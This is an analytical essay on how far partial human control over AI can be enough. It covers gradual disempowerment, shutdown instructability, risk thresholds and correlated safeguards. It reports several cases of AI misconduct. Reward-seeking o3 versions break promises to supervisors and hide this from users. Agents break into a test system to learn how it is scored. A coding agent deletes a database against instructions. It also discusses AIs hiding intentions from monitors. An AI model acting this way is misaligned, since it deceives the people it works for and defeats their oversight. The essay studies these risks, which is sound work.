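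Organisations may come to depend on AI simply by making it work well. Skorburg (2026) points out in *Will AI Harm Us?* that today's agents are much more capable than reliable, which for now makes a sudden takeover less likely. One way to make technology reliable is to fit its surroundings to it. Waymo first deployed its self-driving taxis in a part of suburban Phoenix with new roads and sunny weather. Skorburg expects employers to rebuild human work around AI in a similar way, and worries more about this than about rebellion. Once an office has redesigned its forms, deadlines and jobs for AI, its staff can't easily return to the old way of working.

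Imagine an agency whose 1,000 caseworkers decide 50,000 disability claims a month. At first an AI drafts the decisions and caseworkers correct them. After a year they rarely find anything to correct, so the agency lets the AI decide simple claims, and later all of them. It stops training new caseworkers. Seven years later only 60 remain, and they handle appeals.

An auditor then discovers that the AI wrongly refuses 2,000 people a month because it follows a badly written rule exactly. The supplier needs a year to rebuild and test the system. The director can switch the AI off in seconds, and it won't resist. But the director leaves it on, because the 60 caseworkers could decide only 3,000 claims a month, and 47,000 people would be waiting for a decision after the first month.

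The agency could have kept the switch usable, but keeping more staff would not have been enough by itself. Suppose 40,000 of the monthly claims are renewals and the agency has a standing rule to keep paying existing claimants until someone can review them.

| Fallback when the AI is off | Claims dealt with in the first month | People left waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 caseworkers | 3,000 | 47,000 |
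| 500 caseworkers | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 200 caseworkers and the rule on renewals | 50,000 | 0 |

The rule would mean overpaying some people for a while, but it would let the director stop the AI. The 200 caseworkers would also have to decide some real claims without AI every month, or their skills would fade. A second AI from the same supplier would be a poor substitute for them, because it might follow the same bad rule as the first.

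### Would ownership, votes or helpful AI protect people?

People who no longer work could live on what they own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the objection that companies run by AI and owned by people would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies that AI will become a larger part of the economy anyway, and that the returns have to go somewhere. Human owners would also be reluctant to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own goals. The paper suggests that the remedy for other kinds of disempowerment is political.

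Owning assets protects people's comfort better than it protects their influence. If a family's investments grow by 5% a year after living costs while an AI-run economy grows by 20%, then after 20 years the family is 2.65 times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen by 93%. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. Many of those landowners stayed rich for generations, so their case is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

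Property rights also depend on courts and police. Kulveit and colleagues cite economists who consider whether people might become too weak to preserve these rights. And people who own nothing don't benefit from these rights unless a government gives them a share of ownership while they still have the political power to demand one.

Votes may protect people whose work nobody needs. Governments already support millions of pensioners, partly because pensioners vote. This is good evidence that a group can keep its influence after it stops working. But pensioners live in societies where the workers, officials and soldiers are also people, most of whom expect to grow old. Nobody knows whether votes alone would protect people if almost nobody worked.

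AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out the worry that if AI makes better decisions than people, people will hand most decisions to it and lose control of the future. Its main counterargument is that people already own software far superior to them at particular tasks, and this doesn't generally disempower them. That is a good reason not to treat every delegated decision as a loss of control. But people who use a calculator still decide what to calculate and why, and the counterargument becomes weaker as AI takes over those decisions too.

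An aligned AI could also warn people that they were losing influence, and might notice before they did. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. Warnings can work, as they did when scientists found that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals, and the layer is gradually recovering. But industry could replace those chemicals, whereas a company warned about its dependence on AI may have no affordable replacement, and could go out of business if it heeded the warning and its competitors did not.

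*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios, by asking what mechanisms would drive them. Kulveit and colleagues identify incentives that could reduce people's influence, but they explain less well why the process would continue until people had almost none, instead of stopping when enough voters, owners or officials objected.

### Does power for AI mean less power for people?

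Bales assumes that AI systems will gain great power and asks whether people would lose theirs as a result. The answer depends on what "power" means. Power over someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power to do things is a broader capacity to act, and one party can gain it without taking it from another. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, while patients gain years of active life.

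The usual argument that AI will seek power is about the power to do things, since money and technology help with almost any goal. It does not follow that people must lose power, because the power to do things is different from power over people. AI systems might still use their capacities to disempower people, and Bales distinguishes three possible results. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation leaves people unable to build good lives. Disenfranchisement leaves humanity without influence over the course of civilisation.

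People could live well while having no say in most of what happens. For example, AI systems might leave people most of the Earth's resources and build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

AI would dominate people by force only if it were strong enough to overpower them, but not so strong that it had nothing to gain from their work or to fear from their resistance. Even then, trade might take fewer resources than force and be safer for the AI. Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if some AI systems pursue very large goals without limit, but considers the arguments for such assumptions speculative and the question unsettled.

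Bales examines AI systems that actively seize power and sets the gradual route aside, so these doubts don't refute Kulveit and colleagues. Bales mentions that many systems with modest goals might together strip people of resources, but doesn't analyse that case. The distinctions are still useful for judging the gradual argument. Most of the evidence for that argument concerns people losing influence, which is closer to disenfranchisement. Showing that people would also lose the means to live well would take much more evidence.

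### What researchers have measured so far

No study has shown that societies are already becoming less responsive to people because of AI. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), a review of data on AI and robots, finds that companies are adopting AI faster and that investment in it is large and concentrated. It concludes that work is being redistributed, while people still set goals, handle exceptions and override decisions, and it rejects the claim that AI will eliminate labour. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that MIT researchers looked at over 20 companies and saw staff taking on more supervisory work. Job titles don't show whether these staff have lost influence, because a supervisor may have more influence than before or may approve decisions without understanding them.

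*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people actually use language models. It argues that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win work because they are more efficient, but their results reflect human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still do part of it. Individual use of AI could change society in this way, but how much such teams have changed it has not yet been measured.

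Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could detect the drift earlier. In the economy, researchers could track AI's share of output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. In culture, they could track how much popular material AI produces. In politics, they could study whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand and whether votes still change what governments do. No single measure would be conclusive, since a law could be clear and match what voters wanted even if AI wrote it.

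### Keeping the power to change course

To prevent this failure, partial control has to include a usable alternative to each AI system that society depends on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over. Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations give AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and take some back when it performs worse than the people it replaced. In their proposal, AI could help set everyday goals, which people can check quickly, but people would set strategic goals. They also suggest stricter obligations for AI companies as more of society comes to rely on them, similar to those regulators already impose on the most important banks.

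These steps would keep the off switch usable, but people also need influence that would last even if no one needed their work. Votes that still change policy, widely shared ownership and early taxes on AI could each provide some of that influence. People would do best to secure these while employers and governments still need their cooperation.

Keeping the agency's 200 caseworkers would cost a fifth of its original payroll, and a private company in its position would be tempted to dismiss them. A law could require every hospital, bank and benefits office to work without AI for a few days each year, which would spread the cost among competitors and show which of them could manage. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a limit the more money it costs them. If only some countries accept that cost, the countries where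 people have the least say may end up with the strongest economies.

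## How far can an AI's own values make up for missing control?

People would need fewer fallback staff, emergency drills and waiting periods if they could rely on the AI to behave well. Suppose one system in ten would attempt serious harm once, and safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100. One system in 1,000 would then cause serious harm. If only one system in 1,000 would attempt it, people would be just as safe without safeguards.

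It is hard for people to know which of these situations they are in. To learn what a system would do, they have to test it, read its records, and stop and retrain it when they find something wrong, all of which requires control. A company that drops its safeguards because it trusts its AI's motives also gives up most of its chances of finding out that it was wrong.

### Yampolskiy's dilemma

Yampolskiy argues that people can't have both safety and control. An obedient AI will carry out people's harmful orders. An AI in charge can ignore those orders, but people are then subject to its decisions, however well it treats them.

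He also considers merging a person and an AI into a cyborg. Only the AI half would keep improving, so he expects the human brain to become a bottleneck and eventually play no part in decisions.

A more promising compromise gives each side a veto, so neither is fully in charge. The AI can refuse a harmful order, people can refuse a harmful proposal, and nothing happens unless both agree. If people order something harmful once in 100 decisions, and the AI fails to refuse one in ten of those orders, a harmful order goes ahead once in 1,000 decisions, which makes people safer than if they alone were in command.

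Letting people and the AI veto each other's plans avoids the dilemma only where doing nothing is safe. If the engineers and the AI running a city's power grid veto each other's plans during an ice storm, the city loses power. The human veto also offers little protection if the AI can persuade people to agree to anything.

Alternatively, the AI could make most decisions while people keep the power to stop it. Its motives would then only need to keep it from resisting.

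### An AI that lets people stop it

Carey and Everitt formalize this idea in *Human Control*. They define "shutdown instructability", a variant of corrigibility, and prove that a system with this property shuts down when it should, preserves human autonomy, and doesn't harm its user. A simplified version with a single decision shows why this property can prevent harm.

A person observes something, o, about what the AI is doing, and then either asks it to shut down or lets it carry on. Let on(o) be the benefit the person can expect if the AI carries on, and off(o) the benefit they can expect if it stops. Zero means that the person is as well off as if the AI had never run. The argument needs three conditions:

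- **Obedience:** if the person asks for shutdown, the AI stops.
- **Vigilance:** if on(o) < off(o), the person asks for shutdown.
- **Safe shutdown:** the average of off(o), over everything the person might observe, is at least zero.

When the person asks for shutdown, obedience ensures that they receive off(o). When they don't ask, vigilance ensures that on(o) is at least off(o). Either way, they receive at least off(o), which is at least zero on average, so they can expect to be no worse off for having used the AI.

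The AI's other goals could be badly wrong, and the person would still expect no harm as long as the three conditions held.

The conditions are hard to meet, though. Suppose the hospital's software agent works properly on nine days out of ten and does 2 points' worth of good on each. On the tenth day it starts corrupting drug doses, which would do 30 points' worth of harm if it carried on. If staff notice and can stop it without causing harm, the hospital gains 1.8 points a day on average. If they don't notice, it loses 1.2 points a day. It loses just as much if they notice but can no longer run the hospital without the agent, so that stopping it would do 50 points' worth of harm. In that case they would be right to leave it on, even though it would have obeyed an order to stop.

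Obedience is the only one of the three conditions that depends entirely on the AI. Vigilance depends partly on the AI, which must not hide or distort what people see, and partly on people's ability to recognise trouble, which gets harder as the capability gap widens. Safe shutdown depends on backups and fallback staff, which are needed even if the AI is perfectly obedient.

It is also unclear how to make a superintelligence obedient. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers how an AI might accept constraints that it could overcome. The AI might value accepting them, but giving it that value is the alignment problem again. Engineers might build constraints that no intelligence could get round, but nobody has shown how. An AI that lacked the ability to resist would not be the kind of system in question. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a capable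 AI might see for itself that keeping people's trust helps it do its job.

### From tested to untested situations

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, divides the worry about superintelligence into two claims. The first is that AI agents might become able to permanently disempower all humans against their will. The second is that they might be motivated to do this once they could.

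Carlsmith asks people who find the first claim far-fetched to judge the second separately. If the first were true, everyone would be counting on AI systems not to use an option they had.

Nobody can test the second claim directly, because developers can't responsibly give an AI a real chance of taking over to see what it does. They have to infer what it would do from how it behaves when it has no such chance. An AI that behaves well in those situations might still behave differently if it could take over.

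A convincing simulation would narrow the gap between tests and real use, but newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Nor can tests of today's models establish what the next generation will do. Apollo Research gives this reason in its *Apollo Update May 2026* for making such testing its second priority. It now concentrates on how training shapes a model's preferences.

### Do models want what their developers want?

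Reinforcement learning may teach a model to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes will earn a high score from an automated grader. Researchers call the second kind of model a reward-seeker. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds behave the same way, so a reward-seeker can pass an alignment test as easily as a well-motivated model.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented memos, articles and similar documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

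Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The researchers recorded how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader wants the task done and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader wants honesty and leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
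| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would break the promise more often in the right-hand column. Both versions broke it less often there, and the late version showed a much larger difference. In one run, the late version's reasoning included the fact that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, followed by the question "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It then broke its promise without telling the user.

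The late version broke the promise about as often before it saw the documents as after, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty almost ended the lying. This kind of good behaviour can't replace control, because it depends on the model expecting someone to check.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented EU law, while their preferences among those three changed much less. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, but it often failed for the model trained to please users.

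These versions of o3 are not the model OpenAI released, and o3 dates from 2025. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the same effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

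Some evidence does come from newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, mainly to learn how their test was scored, also behaved much as reward-seekers would.

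### Why training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model.

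A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a strategy doubles in strength each time training rewards it, and a model receives 20 rewards in all. The model starts with a separate habit suited to each environment and a tendency to seek reward that is 10,000 times weaker than any of these habits. If it trains in only one environment, the habit for that environment and reward-seeking both double 20 times, so reward-seeking stays 10,000 times weaker. If training is spread evenly over ten environments, each habit doubles only twice, but reward-seeking still doubles 20 times and ends up about 26 times stronger than any of the habits.

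Developers can't easily avoid this, because they want varied training to make a model useful for many tasks. They also can't simply punish the bad behaviour they find, because a reward-seeker that learns what the grader now penalises will score well again without changing its underlying aim.

Training can still improve behaviour. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report in *Beneficial Trait RL* that OpenAI improved models' results on a range of alignment tests by rewarding traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic scenarios. They reproduced the main results on one open model, which also became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a harmful character, but the results on other models were much weaker.

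AI can speed up this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced each failure, carried over to tests the agents had not used, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But researchers could already measure these failures. If an AI behaves badly only when it believes nobody is measuring, the agents have no score to improve.

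### May people control an AI that resembles a person?

The discussion so far has been about whether people can shape or restrain an AI, not whether they should. The philosopher Sven Nyholm points out that most writing on the subject assumes that more control is always better. He argues that control over oneself is good, but control over another person is usually bad. If a humanlike robot is a person, or even represents one, then complete control over it is, or represents, control over a person. But giving up control could be unsafe. Nyholm advises people to avoid building humanlike robots without a very strong reason, or else to control them in a way that signals distaste for doing so.

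One reply is that people need considerable rather than complete control over an AI, enough to keep it within limits and to step in when necessary. Someone who dictated every detail of what it did would lose most of the benefit of having it. Considerable control over another person is often acceptable. Employers direct their staff and teachers restrain their pupils, but only within the limits of their roles. An employer may insist that work is done properly but has no say over an employee's religion.

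This reply makes partial control look better than full control, both morally and practically. But the comparison with employment fits restraining an AI better than it fits shaping its motives. An employee can resign, and no employer is allowed to change an employee's desires so that they never want to resign. Developers who train an AI to want to be corrected are doing something close to that. This matters only if some AI systems can be wronged. In that case, relying on their values instead of on restraints may be the more troubling form of control, even though it looks gentler.

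### Could people tell a superintelligence what they want?

Even a willing AI needs to know what people want from it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer suspects that people may lack the concepts to tell a superintelligence what they want. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans can't conceive of, so he imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, as the ants understand them.

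In one version, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study the world beyond these tasks, so they can do nothing when a disease kills the colonies. In another, the humans are free to act as they choose and get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They farm thousands of anteaters and release them beside the colonies to have more to kill. The ants could not have forbidden this because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

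Restricting the humans prevents this but makes them less helpful. If they may only answer questions, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away but can't use a fungicide. In the last version, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. The council ends up sending some of the ants through space at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster.

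Conitzer assumes throughout that the alignment works as designed, so none of these failures comes from disobedience. The ants badly need help, but they can get it only by letting human judgement replace their own. This is Yampolskiy's dilemma again, which better motives don't remove.

The analogy may exaggerate the problem, because people can learn new concepts. Nobody in 1800 could have given an opinion on genetic engineering, but legislators now make laws about it. Conitzer accepts that people could still contribute to decisions, with enough effort and help, if AI ends up only somewhat beyond them. He sees no reason to be confident of this, and notes that after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. He also allows that people might settle for one of the restricted versions, provided they admit what they are giving up.

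One view is that if an AI were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, how far its own values could make up for missing control would depend a good deal on whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and act on them without detailed instructions. But people might not like what it found, for example that it should let humanity die out and fill the universe with lizards.

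### Could a well-meaning superintelligence govern?

Rost considers an AI that at least tries to fulfil its mandate. The AI is far more capable than any human institution but has authority over only one limited area, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. People can suspend or replace it and must renew its mandate regularly. Rost applies six tests that draw mainly on what people expect of unelected bodies such as central banks.

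| Test | What it asks | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and assess its reasons? | Fails, and political theory has no remedy yet |
| Non-domination | Can citizens effectively contest its decisions? | Fails, and political theory has no remedy yet |
| Subsidiarity | Does it stay within tasks that lower levels of government can't do? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
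| Resilience | Could society cope if it broke down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Accountability | Can people demand answers and impose penalties? | Depends largely on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

The AI's authority could spread without bad intentions. If it did its first job better than any government could, legislatures would have good reason to give it a second and a third. Even if each transfer were democratic, after enough of them the legislatures would have little left to decide.

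Several of the tests would also fail together for a superintelligence, because following its reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions all require people to evaluate something they can't understand. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but legislators can still question its head and appoint someone else, so one weak check doesn't disable the others.

An obvious objection is that the result follows from the choice of tests, because an AI defined as beyond human understanding will fail any test that requires people to understand it. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies this kind of governance, replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests aren't biased against unelected authority in general, but the failure on legitimacy still follows almost directly from the definition. The more useful result is that good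 motives would fix none of the four failures, though better institutions might fix two of them.

For the same reason, the tests suggest where people could most safely rely on an AI's values. Rost suggests having several AI systems check one another, and limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results. The city's residents can tell whether their lights are on without understanding the AI that runs their power grid, and if its values were slightly wrong, they might notice within a day. They would have no such evidence about an AI that set economic policy for the next 50 years, and by the time its mistakes became obvious, people might no longer be able to reverse the decision.

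## When would limited control be enough?

Even if a city carefully supervised its power grid and the AI running it had good goals, there would still be some chance of catastrophe. Residual risk is the probability of catastrophe with all safeguards in place. Limited control is enough if this risk is acceptably low, so people need to decide how low it must be and find a way to show that a system meets that standard.

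Yampolskiy thinks only complete safety would be enough. Where extinction is possible, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He expects people to make AI safer but never perfectly safe, and says they will get only one chance at the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. After an airliner crash, investigators find the fault and engineers correct it in the rest of the fleet, but nobody would survive an extinction to do the same.

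This is a good reason to demand a much lower risk from AI than from aircraft, but not to demand zero risk. People already live with some chance of extinction from asteroids, and AI might reduce other dangers. Suppose an AI had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone but removed a one-in-a-million chance that a pandemic would do so. A rule against any extinction risk from AI would then make extinction more likely. Yampolskiy's position is stronger as a doubt that anyone could ever show that the risk from a superintelligence was so small.

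### Limits for aircraft and reactors

Societies set limits on tolerable risk for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite one US limit for aircraft and one for nuclear reactors as benchmarks for AI oversight. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter aviation limit and two British limits.

| What the limit covers | Limit |
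|---|---|
| Fatality rate of US aircraft | Below 10^-5 (1 in 100,000) per hour |
| Failures that would prevent a US aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely | At most 10^-9 (1 in a billion) per flight-hour |
| Core damage in a US nuclear reactor | Below 10^-4 (1 in 10,000) per year |
| Death caused by a UK nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 10^-4 per year, broadly acceptable below 10^-6 |

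The two aviation limits measure different outcomes. At a rate of 10^-5 per hour, an aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year would have about a 3% annual chance of a fatality. At 10^-9 per hour, its annual chance of a failure that prevented a safe landing would be about 1 in 330,000. Core damage is a third kind of outcome, because a damaged reactor may still keep its radioactive material inside.

Regulators often recognize a range of risks between those they forbid and those they accept without question. The operator must make risks in this range "as low as reasonably practicable". According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), this usually means adding safeguards until the cost of another one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

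Who has to prove safety matters as much as where the risk limit is set. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that high-stakes industries often have to provide evidence that their risks are below the limit. A reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, and nobody has to prove first that the reactor is dangerous. AI oversight falls far short of this standard. Engels and colleagues estimated that even in the most successful of the games they studied, oversight would fail almost half the time when the AI was much more capable than its overseer.

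These limits also concern accidents that most of humanity would survive. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, the annual probability that a given person dies, from societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people. If each person on Earth had a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying from AI each year, about 8,000 people would die annually, but humanity would survive. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone at once, each person's risk would be the same, but humanity's whole future would be at risk. A limit designed to protect individuals is therefore too loose for extinction risk.

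### What residual risk has anyone proposed for AI?

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who thinks people can choose designs they can control, said people would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year. He gave this figure in December 2025 testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He wanted the risk to be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He said leading experts and company heads had given estimates in the range of 25%, and that nothing they had told the public suggested the real risk was anywhere near his limit.

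*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) gives a much stricter figure. Under British radiation rules, a risk above 10^-6 per year of killing about five people was unacceptable. Killing everyone would cause about a billion times as many deaths, so a consistent policy would require a probability at least a billion times smaller, or less than 10^-15 per year.

Russell's limit is ten million times looser but more useful. It compares AI with a danger that people already face, and reducing one source of extinction risk to a tiny fraction of the others would barely change the total. It would be extremely hard to verify that an AI system meets either limit.

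Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take a different approach and weigh extinction against economic growth. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and can choose between growth of 1.75% a year without transformative AI and much faster growth with it. The AI might also cause immediate extinction. The planner should accept the gamble if the chance of extinction is below

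p = 1 − (welfare without the AI / welfare if the AI turns out well)

The acceptable chance of extinction depends heavily on risk aversion, which in Growiec and Prettner's model also determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With growth of 30% a year and future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if risk aversion were 1. That falls to 0.28% at a risk aversion of 1.5 and to about 0.001% at 2. When risk aversion is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, so even enormous wealth can't compensate for a sizeable chance of losing everything. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which they think fit most of the evidence.

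Discounting makes even the lower figures hard to accept as a standard. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the same planner would agree to certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. With a discount rate of 0.2%, which gives later generations more weight, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction falls from 0.28% to 0.08%. Growiec and Prettner also warn that a few political leaders or chief executives who are unusually willing to take risks may make the real decision.

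AI companies mostly avoid such numbers. Ziosi and colleagues explain that companies usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A model that reaches one could do harm, but the threshold doesn't measure how likely that harm is. Many companies also look at marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If a company approved each new model as long as it was no more than 10% riskier than the one before, the twentieth could carry almost seven times the original risk.

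*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for how well it set a risk tolerance. The developer referred to "acceptable" levels of risk without defining them and had no criteria for accepting risk from misalignment.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends deciding in advance how much risk is tolerable, so that a company can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it warns that estimates of AI risk are unreliable and that a fixed limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. It therefore suggests that the limits should inform decisions but not determine them. This is sensible for now, although a limit that never determines a decision would not restrain a company that wanted to go ahead.

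People may also choose a plan without finding its risk tolerable, so the best available control can still fall short of enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the slowdown he recommends, but still prefers it to the alternatives.

### How small risks add up

The figures that follow are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk from AI. If the chance of catastrophe is r each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

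1 − (1 − r)^n

| Annual risk | Total over 10 years | Total over 50 years | Total over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1%, constant | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A small yearly risk adds up to a large one if it never falls. In the bottom row, the total is about 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which never exceeds 2%. A constant yearly risk of 0.1% starts ten times lower, but its total reaches about 2% after 20 years. Over long periods, how fast people improve their control can therefore matter more than how good it is at the start.

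Adding safeguards can reduce the risk, but how much it helps depends on whether they fail together. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three. If there is also a 5% chance of a shared flaw that defeats all of them, such as an AI that has learned to hide its intentions from every monitor, the chance that all three fail rises to about 5%, which is about 50 times higher.

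With a fourth safeguard that had the same flaw, the total would still be about 5%. A fourth that also missed 10% of dangerous actions but did not share the flaw would reduce the total to about 0.5%. A mediocre safeguard can therefore reduce the total more than an excellent one if it works differently from the rest and the excellent one does not.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far this problem affects alignment methods by comparing seven methods with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or an AI that pretends to be aligned. The methods that fit most easily into current training, including learning from human or AI feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Debate complemented a technique that finds and adjusts concepts inside a model, because most conditions likely to defeat one would not defeat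 the other. Six of the seven methods relied on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they reasoned about these weaknesses without testing them. They argue that the methods with the fewest shared weaknesses tend to cost more or make the AI less capable, so competing companies have a reason to choose safeguards that are likely to fail together.

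### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

How much risk people should accept also depends on what they stand to lose. Stix and colleagues divide failures of control into three degrees, according to how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's database although its instructions were to change nothing.
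- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

Stix and colleagues put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapting a threshold the US government has used for national emergencies. They found only 12 scenarios in the literature detailed enough for their cost to be estimated, of which eight described bounded loss and four described extinction.

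People can tolerate fairly frequent deviations if they learn from them. The UK AI Security Institute found that its agents' unsanctioned actions in July caused no real-world harm, so the incident counts as a deviation, and the institute tightened its safeguards in response. Bounded losses should be rare, and a limit like Russell's makes sense for strict loss. But Stix and colleagues warn that a deviation may be an early sign of something worse. Their economic measure also leaves out the gradual loss of human influence, which could become permanent even while incomes kept rising.

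Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability" in which a single malfunction could cause bounded or strict loss of control. They think such a malfunction would very likely happen eventually. Society would therefore have to keep the danger in "perennial suspension" by planning for specific threats, restricting where people use the AI, monitoring it and preparing for emergencies for as long as it remained in use. People would have to reassess the danger whenever the system's abilities, access or surroundings changed.

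Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from this state eventually lead to a loss of control, but they don't estimate how likely that is in any given year. Their conclusion holds if the annual chance of a spark that gets past the safeguards stays above some fixed level, as in the top two rows of the table, but it need not hold if that chance keeps falling fast enough. Indefinite suspension is possible in principle, but only if people keep improving their control or remove some of the access that makes the AI dangerous.

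### Reversing errors and stopping the system

Seven conditions would help to make limited control enough, and taking them away one at a time shows how much depends on each.

If people can't reverse errors, every failure of control is permanent. Suppose control fails in 1% of years, but people recover fully from 99 failures in 100. The chance of a permanent loss is 0.01% a year, or about 0.5% over 50 years. If people can never recover, the chance over 50 years is about 39%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes the capacity to prevent a catastrophe from the capacity to survive and rebuild after one.

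Extremely reliable prevention can make up for being unable to reverse errors. Nobody can undo an air crash, but people fly because crashes are so rare. However, engineers made flying reliable partly by studying crashes, and to learn the same way with AI, people will need to survive many early mistakes.

People must also remain able to stop the AI without severe disruption. If a benefits agency can't pay claims without the AI, auditors can find an error but the agency will leave the system running. Even a perfectly corrigible AI wouldn't help, because nobody would dare order it to stop. Automatic limits would still work against dangers that engineers had foreseen. For other dangers, nothing replaces a way to stop the AI without severe disruption, and without one people often can't reverse errors either.

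### The capability gap and the AI's motives

If the capability gap keeps growing, safeguards tested on one generation of AI may fail on the next, because overseers will understand less of what they see and their earlier evidence will be less relevant.

A persistently hostile AI is dangerous because, unlike an ordinary malfunction, it can search for the weakest safeguard and wait until nobody is watching. If a barrier stops 999 attempts in 1,000, an AI that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That chance would be higher if the AI learned from each failure.

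Limiting how much more capable an AI is than its overseers can partly make up for bad motives. If the gap is small, the overseers have a reasonable chance of catching an early attempt to act on them and then retraining or deleting the system. Good motives could also make up for a large gap, but people would have to know that the motives were good, which is harder to establish when the gap is large. Limiting the gap is therefore safer. If the gap is unlimited and the AI is hostile, partial control will almost certainly fail.

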